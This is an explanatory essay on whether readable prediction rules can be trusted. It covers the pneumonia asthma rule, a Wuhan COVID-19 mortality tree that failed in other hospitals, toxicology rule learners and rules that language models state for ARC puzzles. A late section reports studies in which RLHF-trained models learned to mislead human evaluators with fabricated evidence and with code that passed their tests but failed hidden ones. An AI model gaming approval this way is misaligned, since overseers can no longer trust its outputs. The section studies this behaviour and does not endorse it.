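The chest-pain pattern may have a different explanation. The 2015 list of variables has a history of chest pain, while the 1997 list instead has pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia can cause. If the two entries are the same variable, it may describe a symptom of the current illness rather than an old complaint that had made patients and doctors watchful.

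People caught the asthma rule because they could read it and it looked odd. But they read only that one rule, and the model as a whole was not readable in the strict sense. The rule sets that Cooper and colleagues evaluated had between 90 and 427 rules and used weighted voting to settle conflicts, so nobody would apply one by hand.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the team decided against using them on patients. They reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the networks had too, and might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. Nobody confirmed this by showing what the networks had learned. Logistic regression, which predicts risk from a weighted sum of the findings, did learn the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

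### Is the intensive-care explanation right?

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* states the intensive-care explanation as fact but gives no figures to support it. In Caruana's later account, the doctors thought the explanation was probable. The 46 variables could not be used to test it because they did not include treatment. None of the published accounts described here compares how often patients with and without asthma went to intensive care.

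More recent hospital data fit the rule but not the usual explanation for it. *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (Zein and Erzurum, 2017) compared 23,386 US patients with asthma to 203,603 without, all in hospital in 2012 with pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection. After adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other illnesses, the odds of dying in hospital were 59% lower for patients with asthma. Their odds of going to intensive care were 20% lower, although the margin of error runs from 1% to 36%. Their stays were also shorter and cheaper.

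If extra intensive care explained the lower mortality, we would expect patients with asthma to receive it more often, not less. The comparison isn't exact, because these patients fell ill more than 20 years later, many did not have pneumonia, and the researchers excluded smokers. Zein and Erzurum suggest a biological cause. In asthma, parts of the immune system are constantly active, which may help the body clear bacteria.

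Their data also fit another explanation. Doctors who worry about asthma may admit asthmatic patients with milder infections, and milder cases would have fewer deaths, less intensive care and shorter stays. The 1997 database also did not distinguish "no asthma" from a chart that never mentioned asthma, so patients too sick to give their history may have ended up in the "no asthma" group and raised its death rate.

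The size of the effect in the additive model is also hard to interpret, because one of the 46 variables counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, a patient has. Asthma therefore contributes to the prediction both through its own term and through the disease count. A negative score for asthma may partly mean that asthma is less dangerous than the average disease on the list.

The right explanation matters to anyone who wants to use the rule. If asthma protects patients biologically, some of the protection might remain at home. If prompt treatment protects them, sending them home removes that protection. If hospitals admit asthmatic patients with milder illness, the rule compares them with sicker patients who don't have asthma, and gives no reason to think that asthma makes staying at home safer. Whichever explanation is true, the team was right not to act on the rule, because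 nobody knew which it was. The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Treatment thresholds and misleading risk curves

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for direct evidence that treatment creates patterns of this kind. They started with the same pneumonia database. In their additive model, the odds of dying were 20% lower for patients with a history of asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with a history of chest pain. They then turned to laboratory tests, where doctors often start a treatment when a result crosses a round number.

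Suppose the risk of death without treatment would rise slowly with blood sodium, from 20% just below 150 units to 21% just above. If doctors start a treatment at 150 that cuts the risk by a third, the recorded risk drops from 20% to 14% at that point. A program that learns from the records will predict a lower risk for patients just above 150 than for patients just below it.

Lengerich and colleagues found a curve like this in three sets of intensive-care records from one hospital, together spanning about three decades. The risk of death rose as sodium went above the healthy range of 135 to 145, then fell above 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. In the newest records, which include treatments, doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients with very high sodium.

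Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, gave a similar result. In the newest records, risk was highest at moderately raised levels of 3 to 5 and dropped sharply above them. This drop was stronger than in the previous set of records. Use of continuous dialysis jumped at 3 and again at 6. Other distortions, sudden rises in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60, had smoothed out over the years, though one at 80 remained.

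This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the asthma rule because the researchers could compare the risk curve with recorded treatments, but it shows only that the two change together. Lengerich and colleagues say that establishing a causal link will require studies that follow patients forward in time, and that some jumps in the curve may come from sparse data.

The study also shows more clearly than the 1990s project could that unreadable models learn the same wrong rules. Lengerich and colleagues report that the asthma, lung-disease and chest-pain effects do not depend on the type of model, and that any accurate model of the intensive-care data will have learned that severe sodium excess is less risky than moderate excess. The fault is in what the records measure. Readability helps people find it, but not equally for every reader. As Caruana says of the asthma rule, nobody needs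 a medical background to question it. A rule that a sodium level of 156 is safer than one of 149 would mean little to most people outside medicine. Lengerich and colleagues wrote statistical tests that search the curves for sudden jumps and reversals, rather than relying on readers to spot them.

### A COVID-19 tree with three blood tests

The asthma rule attracted attention because it seemed wrong. A decision tree from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic seemed right. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients*, used blood samples from 485 patients in the region of Wuhan, China. Their program picked out three tests. The first measures lactic dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that damaged tissue releases. The second measures C-reactive protein (CRP), a sign of inflammation, and the third the share of white blood cells that are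 lymphocytes, which tends to fall in severe illness. The tree runs:

- If LDH is 365 units per litre or more, predict death.
- Otherwise, if CRP is below 41.2 milligrams per litre, predict survival.
- Otherwise, if lymphocytes make up more than 14.7% of white blood cells, predict survival.
- Otherwise, predict death.

Yan and colleagues reported that the three tests predicted deaths more than 10 days ahead with over 90% accuracy. They described the tree as a simple and operable rule for deciding which patients to treat first, and pointed out that high LDH fits what doctors know about tissue damage in pneumonia. Part of the case for the tree was therefore that it was readable and medically plausible.

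The researchers built the tree with data from 375 of the patients and tested it on the other 110. It predicted that 94 of the test patients would live, and all of them did. Of the 16 it predicted would die, 13 did. But the test included only 13 deaths, and a rule that catches 80% of deaths in the long run would still catch all 13 about one time in 18.

Other researchers retrained the tree 1,000 times, each time on a different random 70% of the training patients, and tested every resulting tree on the same 110 test patients. On average, 70% of the patients whom a tree predicted would die did die (range 52% to 81%), and the trees correctly predicted 86% of the deaths (range 62% to 100%). The published tree scored 81% and 100%, the top of both ranges.

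The timing of the blood samples also made outcomes easier to predict than they would be in practice. The headline result used each patient's last complete sample, which might have been taken shortly before death or discharge, but a doctor deciding whom to treat first has only the early samples.

### The tree in other hospitals

Several groups soon tested the tree on their own patients. *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19* (Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues) used data from the Netherlands, and *Challenges in the application of a mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Makhija, Bhatia and colleagues, 2021) used records from two hospitals in New Delhi. *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19* (Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues, 2022) later applied the tree to the Dutch data, to French patients in intensive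 care and to 344 of the Wuhan patients.

The groups reported different kinds of percentages. The Wuhan figures of 100% and 81% are the shares of *predictions* that came true. The Indian figures are the shares of *patients* whose outcome the tree predicted correctly, 65% of those who survived and 88% of those who died. Chatterjee and colleagues label their figures for the tree "sensitivity" and "specificity", which would be shares of patients, but the figures match the numbers of patients only as shares of predictions. The table treats them as shares of predictions and converts all the results to counts.

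| Patients | Deaths the tree predicted | Survivals the tree predicted | Share of predicted deaths that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wuhan, test set** | 13 of 13 | 94 of 97 (97%) | 81% |
| **Wuhan, 344 patients** | 144 of 154 (94%) | 152 of 190 (80%) | 79% |
| **New Delhi** | 22 of 25 (88%) | 62 of 95 (65%) | 40% |
| **Netherlands** | 53 of 61 (87%) | 97 of 244 (40%) | 27% |
| **France, intensive care** | 39 of 42 (93%) | 13 of 74 (18%) | 39% |

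The tree identified most deaths everywhere, but outside China it did so by predicting death for many patients who survived. It predicted that 200 of the 305 Dutch patients would die, and 61 did. In the French intensive-care units, it predicted 100 deaths among 116 patients. A hospital can't use such a rule to decide whom to treat first, because it would give most patients priority. The result for the 344 Wuhan patients in the second row is not a real exception, because most of them must have been among the patients Yan and colleagues used to build the tree. The test set had only 13 deaths.

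Chatterjee and colleagues list the typical test results in each country, and these explain much of the failure. In the Wuhan data, the median LDH was 558 for patients who died and 251 for survivors, so a cut-off of 365 separates the two medians. In the French data, the medians were 493 and 389. More than half of the French survivors were therefore above 365, and the tree wrongly predicted their deaths from LDH alone. The median share of lymphocytes was 6% for patients who died and 24% for survivors in Wuhan, 11% and 15% in the Netherlands, and 9% for both groups in France. A Dutch survivor with the median value on all three tests would have had a CRP above the tree's cut-off, and the tree would have predicted survival only because the patient's lymphocyte share was 0.3 percentage points above its cut-off.

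The tree's rule "LDH is 365 or more" does not specify which test kit it applies to. Makhija and colleagues explain that laboratories use two kinds of kit for LDH, one with a normal range of 135 to 250 and the other with a normal range of 240 to 480. A result of 400 is normal on the second kit, but the tree would predict death. The Indian hospitals used the second kit and the Wuhan hospitals most likely used the first, so Makhija and colleagues had to convert the Indian values before they could apply the tree.

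The Indian results were the most encouraging outside China. Makhija and colleagues conclude that the tree predicts deaths well but does particularly badly on severity, because it predicted survival for only 10 of the 30 severely ill patients who survived. The same results also suggest that the tree is useful for deciding who needs attention, even though many of the people it flagged recovered. It predicted death more often as severity increased, for 9% of the mild cases, 26% of the moderate ones, 67% of the severe ones who survived and 88% of those who died.

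However, the Indian sample was small and unusual. The hospitals had data on 841 patients but had done all the necessary tests on only 120, and doctors may have ordered more tests for patients who worried them. Makhija and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between countries, including access to care, age and genetics, but their data are not enough to tell which of these are responsible.

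Chatterjee and colleagues tested a model that used only the patient's age. In the Dutch data, it predicted deaths better than the tree, with an AUC of 0.775 against 0.633. AUC tends to favour a graded score over a yes-or-no rule, but age was also better at a single cut-off, where it correctly identified 56 of the 61 patients who died and 142 of the 244 who survived. In the Wuhan data, the tree had a slightly higher AUC than age (0.868 against 0.833), though the difference could be chance.

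### Did more complicated COVID-19 models do better?

There is less evidence on whether unreadable models failed in the same way. Because the tree had performed poorly, Bhatia, Makhija and colleagues (2022), in *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients*, built a new model for Indian patients that combined 100 trees and used 33 measurements. It correctly classified 86% of 73 held-back patients. But those patients came from the same hospitals as the training data, so the model has passed only the kind of test that the Wuhan tree also passed.

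Models that were not trees also did poorly. Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, combined LDH, CRP and the lymphocyte count with age and sex in a regression model. Its AUC was 0.91 in the small Italian group it learned from but 0.60 in 62 critically ill patients from a later group, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. In the French data, age alone scored 0.645, and a fuller model from Chatterjee and colleagues scored only 0.664. Among patients who are all sick enough for intensive care, a few early measurements may not be much help in predicting who will die.

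Some models from China worked abroad. In *Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues (2021) found eight published models, all developed on Chinese patients, that they could run on 207 patients in Chicago. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. The best used three variables and scored higher than the model the researchers had built from their own hospital's data (0.84), although the margins of error overlap. Because laboratory results were missing, the published models could give no prediction for 27% of patients on average.

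The Wuhan tree's readability helped persuade people to trust it. It also made the tree easy to check, because any hospital with the three test results could apply it without special software. Doctors discovered the problem by comparing the tree's predictions with outcomes. Reading its four lines would not have revealed the problem, because the tests were sensible and the cut-offs ran in the expected direction.

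### A simple tree that remained stable

A later tree for COVID-19 patients shows that a short model can last. *Development and evaluation of regression tree models for predicting in-hospital mortality* (Schut, Dongelmans and colleagues, 2024) used records of 13,369 patients from 70 Dutch intensive-care units, of whom 3,726 died. Its tree for newly admitted patients has seven paths and uses only age and the number of chronic illnesses. Patients under 59 with at most one chronic illness had a 91% chance of surviving, and patients aged 78 or over had a 41% chance.

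The researchers checked the tree against six surges of the pandemic between February 2020 and November 2021, during which the virus and its treatment changed. Survival within each group of patients stayed broadly similar from surge to surge, though it varied more in the small groups. They also rebuilt the tree on 200 random resamples of the data. The program chose age in all 200 trees, the number of chronic illnesses in 198, and the surge in which a patient fell ill in only 18.

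The data used to build the tree included all these surges, so the comparison shows that its performance was stable, not that it works on new patients. Schut and colleagues also tested it on data that ran until January 2023, where its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.72 originally. If that dataset still included the original patients, the result is weaker evidence that the tree works on new ones. Nobody in this work tested the tree outside the Netherlands.

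The Dutch tree differs from the Wuhan tree in several ways that could explain its stability. It learned from about 20 times as many deaths as the Wuhan training data contained, and hundreds of times as many as the Wuhan test set. It uses age, which does not depend on a laboratory's choice of kit or the day of the blood test. It also gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. Its reported AUC of 0.72 is modest, and the Wuhan tree looked far more accurate when it was new.

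### Logic programs and cancer in rodents

Researchers put induced logic programs through a harder kind of test in the 1990s. The US National Toxicology Program tests whether chemicals cause cancer by giving them to rats and mice, which takes years. In *Prediction of rodent carcinogenicity bioassays from molecular structure using inductive logic programming*, King and Srinivasan (1996) tried to predict the results with Progol, a program that induces logical rules. Its rules describe arrangements of atoms and bonds that are associated with cancer, so a chemist can read them as warnings about parts of a molecule.

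No expert or other program was significantly more accurate than Progol on a set of chemicals about which they had already made predictions. Across the whole database, however, the researchers estimated its accuracy at only 63%. The rules had never fitted their data perfectly, and the researchers did not claim that they had.

In 1997, Srinivasan, King and colleagues opened the problem to everyone with *The Predictive Toxicology Evaluation Challenge*, which asked for predictions on 30 more chemicals. Srinivasan, King and Bristol assessed the entries in 1999. To their surprise, the machine-learned models were at least as accurate as those based on toxicologists' expertise. The models also combined chemical structure with biological test results in a way that was unusual in toxicology and suggested new lines of work.

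The models' predictions had held up reasonably well, but the toxicological side of the assessment was less favourable. Even the most symbolic models, the ones closest to readable rules, took considerable effort to interpret, and the assessors thought this was enough to keep toxicologists from fully accepting them. Someone who knows the notation can read a logical rule about atoms and bonds, but toxicologists think in terms of chemical groups and biological mechanisms.

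In a second contest, in 2000 and 2001, fourteen groups submitted 111 models that predicted cancer separately for male and female rats and mice. *Statistical evaluation of the Predictive Toxicology Challenge 2000–2001* (Toivonen and colleagues, 2003) found that five of the 111 did better than random guessing at the 5% significance level, without correcting for the number of models. If all 111 had been guessing, we would expect five or six to pass.

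The best single result, a model for female mice, had less than a 0.2% probability of arising by chance. That is stronger evidence, but among 111 independent guessers, the chance that at least one would do as well is still up to about 20%. This is the same problem as searching through many rules, except that the search was spread across many researchers.

The entries used a range of learning methods, so the weak results are not evidence against logic programs or readable models in particular. Toxicology experts reviewed the models separately from the statistical scoring. Two of the three models they found most interesting, one from Leuven for male mice and one from Kwansei for female rats, were also among the better performers. Toivonen and colleagues believed that these contained a small but real amount of toxicological knowledge. The agreement between the expert review and the scoring supports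 the two models more than either test would alone, but two models are too few to show that experts can generally tell from reading a rule whether it will work on new chemicals.

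## Rules that language models write in words or code

The program that learned rules about cancer in rodents could combine only the facts about molecules that researchers had encoded. A *large language model*, a neural network trained to continue text, has a much wider vocabulary. Given a few examples, it can propose a rule in plain English or as a computer program. Nobody can read the network itself, but a rule it writes is a readable model if it is short enough for a person to apply by hand.

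### How a language model infers a rule

Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, describe a procedure in which a language model proposes rules and an ordinary program tests them. The language model, in their case OpenAI's GPT-4, sees $k$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its output $y_i$, and proposes up to five rules. The program runs each rule $h$ on the examples and scores it by the share it gets right:

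$$s(h) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[h(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

If a rule is in English, the language model first turns it into Python code. The program keeps the highest-scoring rule. If that rule fails on some examples, the program sends the model each failure, with the expected output and the rule's output, and prompts it to revise the rule. The process ends when a rule gets every example right, or after three rounds.

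In one illustration, the task is to work out which item someone picks from a list. "Take the smallest item" fits the first two examples, but the last example rules it out and supports "take the first item". If the last list had also begun with its smallest number, the wrong rule would have scored perfectly and the process could have stopped there.

The procedure helped on puzzles about lists of numbers. The final rule got every new example right in 42% of the puzzles with a single proposal, and in 61% with five proposals per round and up to three rounds. But models sometimes did worse with more proposals. When GPT-4 had to infer the grammar of a tiny invented language from 14 examples, it solved 95% of the puzzles with one proposal per round and 85% with five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that picking the best of several rules by their score on the examples may have led to overfitting.

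*Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar procedure to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid of each pair becomes the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. GPT-4 wrote 64 ideas in English for each puzzle, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight programs for each of those. This solved 30 of 100 puzzles, compared with 17 when GPT-4 answered directly. Programs that reproduced all the examples almost always got the new grid right. But one designer made the examples and the new grid to illustrate the same idea, so this tests the programs only on cases from the same source.

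### One puzzle and two rules that fit it

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) includes a puzzle in which the input is a strip of coloured squares and the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 received the colours as number codes and stated a different rule, which was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule fitted all the examples and also gave the right answer for the new strip.

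The strips below are invented, but they show how this can happen:

| Strip | Middle square | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 4 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 3 6 3 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 2 4 (new) | 2 | 4 |

If the first three strips are the examples, both rules get a perfect score, so the program has no failures to send back. The rules give different answers only on the fourth strip. A person who saw the first strip as red, grey and orange squares would be unlikely to think of Claude's rule, because it depends on the order of the colours' codes, which is arbitrary. If the code for grey were 9 instead of 5, the first strip would read 2 9 7, and Claude's rule would pick orange.

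### How often the models missed the intended idea

In a study first posted in October 2025, Beger and colleagues examined how common such rules are. They used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that resemble ARC but are designed to be easy for people. Its 480 puzzles cover 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom", with ten tasks per concept and three new grids per task. They tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, giving each puzzle either as text (rows of number codes) or as an image. Each model had to return its answer grid and state the rule in English.

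The researchers called a rule "correct-intended" if it fitted the examples and captured the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples without capturing that idea, and "incorrect" if it did not fit the examples. One team member graded each rule, a second reviewed the grade, and the team discussed disagreements. As a check, four people independently graded 192 rules, and each pair agreed on 85% of them on average. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

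The table shows the rules that came with correct grids. The models received text input, had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. The human answers come from an earlier study in which people saw images.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Correct but unintended | Incorrect rule | Could not be graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
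| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| **People** | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that missed the idea, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the graders could not classify 19% of the human rules. If all of those missed the idea, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. The earlier study collected no rules from people whose grids were wrong. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw number codes.

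About 30% of the models' rules that fitted the examples were unintended with text input, and 27% with images. These figures include cases where the model's grid was wrong. With text, the share was highest for puzzles about which shape lies at the bottom of a three-dimensional stack (71%), followed by cleaning up stray squares (52%) and horizontal and vertical (45%). With images, the stack puzzles again had the highest share (63%), followed by same and different (48%) and cleaning up (40%).

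Unintended rules came with a wrong answer on the new grid much more often than intended rules did. For text input, the published percentages correspond to 312 unintended rules across the three models, of which 154 (49%) came with a wrong grid, compared with 86 of the 772 intended rules (11%). Harder puzzles may explain part of the gap, since they could produce both more shortcuts and more slips. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour code, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but Gemini's answer on the new grid was wrong.

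Other unintended rules passed. For one stack puzzle, Claude's rule was to pick the colour that filled the smallest share of the box around it. The rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all the new grids for that task, but it would fail on a stack whose bottom shape was densely filled.

When given the puzzles as images, the models often stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced a correct grid for only 29%, often because it misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times with text input, only about 55% of each model's rules received the same grade every time, so the results show general tendencies more than fixed habits.

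Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules wrong, since more than one rule can fit the same examples. Puzzle designers have to decide by convention which rule is right. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) state in *ARCANA*, a newer collection of grid puzzles, that if several rules fit, the right one is the one most natural to humans. That works for puzzles written by people for people, but in a hospital the rule that seems most natural may be wrong.

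### People's wrong rules, rebuilt as programs

People infer wrong rules too, but they rarely write them down. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (November 2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues reconstructed such rules from wrong answers that more than 1,700 people had given to ARC puzzles. For each wrong answer, they gave a language model a program for the correct rule, and the model proposed small edits to it. They ran every edited program and kept those that produced exactly the same wrong answer. After setting aside trivial errors, they found a matching program for 49% of 7,402 wrong answers.

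The wrong rules were often simpler than the right ones. On the 400 puzzles with human-written programs, the reconstructed programs were 19% shorter on average than the correct ones. The editing method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers also ran it on correct answers, where it shortened programs by 5%. The difference of 14 percentage points is the better estimate of how much people simplify. On the other 400 puzzles, this difference was about 21 points.

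In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. When a reconstructed rule fitted only some of the examples, it was more likely to fit the first than the last, perhaps because people settle on a rule early and stop checking.

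Only 1.7% of the reconstructed wrong answers came from a rule that fitted every example, about 21% came from rules that fitted some, and the rest came from rules that fitted none. Running the rules on the examples would therefore have exposed nearly all of these human mistakes. But a program that produces a person's wrong answer is not necessarily the rule they had in mind, since several programs often produce the same wrong grid. Half of the wrong answers also remain unexplained.

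The researchers did the same for two recent models whose weights are public. The weakest setup solved 25% of the puzzles, and 3% of its reconstructed wrong rules fitted every example. The strongest, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 81%, and 6.7% of its reconstructed wrong rules did. The stronger model makes far fewer mistakes, so it doesn't necessarily produce more wrong rules that fit every example. But checking against the examples is less likely to catch the wrong rules it does produce.

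### Results for newer models

The three models in the ConceptARC study date from 2025, and newer models solve most of the original ARC puzzles. Two later tests suggest that the problem persists. Neither test separates intended rules from unintended ones, so the 30% figure applies only to the older models.

In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the number codes with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves every puzzle the same but removes the numerical order. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from about 79% to 65% on the original ARC puzzles and from 23% to 15% on a harder set. The drops could mean that the model used shortcuts like "second smallest", or that it had seen many such puzzles in number form during training and was less used to symbols.

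*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), by three members of the same team, asked five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write their rule for each puzzle as a program. A program counted as right only if it also worked on many freshly generated grids. The models, mostly run at low reasoning settings, wrote correct programs for only 6% to 25% of 50 new handmade puzzles.

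For the original ARC puzzles, the researchers also tested the programs on a broader set of generated grids, and only about 3% of the programs across all the puzzles still worked. In one puzzle, every example is a grid of three columns with one grey square in each row, and the position of the grey square determines the row's colour. The broader set includes wider grids divided into three zones. The researchers consider this test too demanding because nothing in the examples suggests the wider version. It is still a clear case of distribution shift, and a user who had read only the program and the examples would not have expected the change.

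### Stated rules that the model does not follow

A language model can also write a rule and then not follow it. For the strip 6 2 4, a model might write "return the middle square" and then answer 4 instead of 2. The rule is right, but it does not describe how the model reached its answer.

Qiu and colleagues found a large gap of this kind in 2023. A program using GPT-4's grammar rules for the invented language solved more than 80% of the puzzles, but GPT-4 solved almost none when it applied the same rules itself. The gap was much smaller in the ConceptARC study, where each model gave its rule and its grid in the same answer. With text input, the rule and grid matched in 92% to 98% of the cases that could be checked.

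In the more recent *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues asked models to write a program for a puzzle's rule, judge whether other pairs of grids followed the rule, make up a new pair, and work backwards from an output to an input. They then selected the programs that got all of a puzzle's original examples and its test grid right. The models' other answers agreed with these programs 99% of the time when those answers were right, but only 21% of the time when they were wrong.

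The 21% covers only mistakes, so it doesn't show that models usually ignore their rules. If a program is right about a case, a wrong answer must disagree with it. In about four out of five mistakes, the model departed from a rule it had written correctly elsewhere. In the rest, the answer agreed with the program, so the program was also wrong about that case, even though it had passed on the puzzle's own grids. The models answered each question in a fresh conversation, without access to their programs.

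A written rule is a readable model only if a computer or a person applies it. If the language model answers each case itself, its rule is just an explanation, and may not describe how the model reaches its answers.

### Training on human approval

Testing a rule on examples doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but training the language model that proposes the rule usually does. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters can't tell a convincing mistake from a right answer, this training rewards both.

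In a made-up example, half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, so overall approval is 62.5%. If the model learns to make its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of them, overall approval rises to 75% even though the model is right no more often. At the original approval rates, the model would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 86% to reach 75% approval.

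*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the text and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs for 250 questions, from both before and after the training.

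The training signals imitated human judgment. For the questions, one signal was based on users' general preferences between chatbots, and another on human ratings of arguments about such texts. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
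|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions, general preferences** | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| **Questions, ratings of arguments** | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| **Programs, two easiest tests** | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

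Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the question task. During training, the code cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the model that supplied the reward was never given the text at all. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could depend only on how good its arguments sounded. When the researchers repeated the general-preferences version with full texts, a newer model and step-by-step prompting, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the texts cut short again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

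Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions of the experiment. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since human raters often can't check long texts either. In the original experiment, people still approved more wrong answers after the training. But this is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and it better illustrates what happens when neither the model nor the judge has the information needed to be right. People who approve a rule without outcomes from the place where it will be used similarly lack information they need to judge it.

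Other work supports the general concern, which Chandna and colleagues share. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%. On a test set about marketplaces, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in preference data can make a model agree with its users too readily.

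None of these experiments required a model to infer a rule from examples, but the programs in Wen and colleagues' second task come close, because people had to judge code they could read. The critique affects that task less, although about a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short. After training, the wrong programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one case, evaluators could easily find the mistake in the tidier program written before training. The program written after training passed all the tests they wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program. This suggests that clear code helps people find mistakes, but the experiment did not vary clarity separately from everything else training changed.

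## Why a wrong rule can seem right

Training on human approval can make a language model's mistakes more convincing. Most programs that learn rules from tables of data have no such training. They search for rules that fit the data, but readers still find some of these rules far more convincing than others that fit equally well. Readers are swayed partly by a rule's length, its wording and whether it agrees with what they already know. They are also swayed by the feeling of understanding, which a false rule can give them just as a true one can.

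### Longer rules can be more convincing

Fürnkranz and colleagues ran five online experiments on the plausibility of learned rules, meaning how likely readers are to accept them as right. The 390 participants, from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, compared two rules in 2,056 judgments and rated the relevance of a single property or condition in another 902.

The rules came from four datasets covering poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths by country, quality of living in cities, and film ratings. The researchers chose subjects in which most people can understand a rule but can't reliably tell whether it is true, so participants had to rely on common sense.

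The researchers assembled 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter rule and a longer one of about the same quality. Some pairs came from a program that lists all rules above a minimum accuracy and coverage. The researchers paired rules from this list if both correctly classified at least one case in common. Other pairs came from a program that built two rules from the same starting example, using a different scoring formula for each. One formula favors conditions that quickly exclude wrong cases, which gives short rules. The other favors conditions that keep as many right cases as possible, which gives long ones. The same formulas produced the two Mushroom rule lists described earlier.

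In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise, and the long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants answered on a five-step scale, from strongly preferring one rule to strongly preferring the other. The instructions told them that the rules might be wrong and that they did not have to check the facts.

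Fürnkranz and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure the link between a rule's length and people's preference for it. τ is positive if people tend to prefer the longer rule more strongly as the difference in length grows, negative if they tend to prefer the shorter one, and zero if length makes no difference. The last column is for a separate group of participants who had to show that they understood the word "and".

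| Subject | Pairs | Judgments in first group | τ, first group | τ, group tested on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traffic deaths** | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | not analysed |
| **Quality of living** | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| **Films** | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | not analysed |
| **Mushrooms** | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

In the first group, people preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and length made no significant difference for traffic and films. The mushroom result is the strongest, but it depends on only ten pairs. The analysis treats each of the 250 judgments as a separate observation, so a peculiarity of a few pairs could account for much of the result. The better-supported finding is that people did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects, although many designers of learning programs assume that they do. *Towards Interpretable Rule Learning* (Fürnkranz, 2024) still listed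 this assumption among the common ones that the evidence does not always support.

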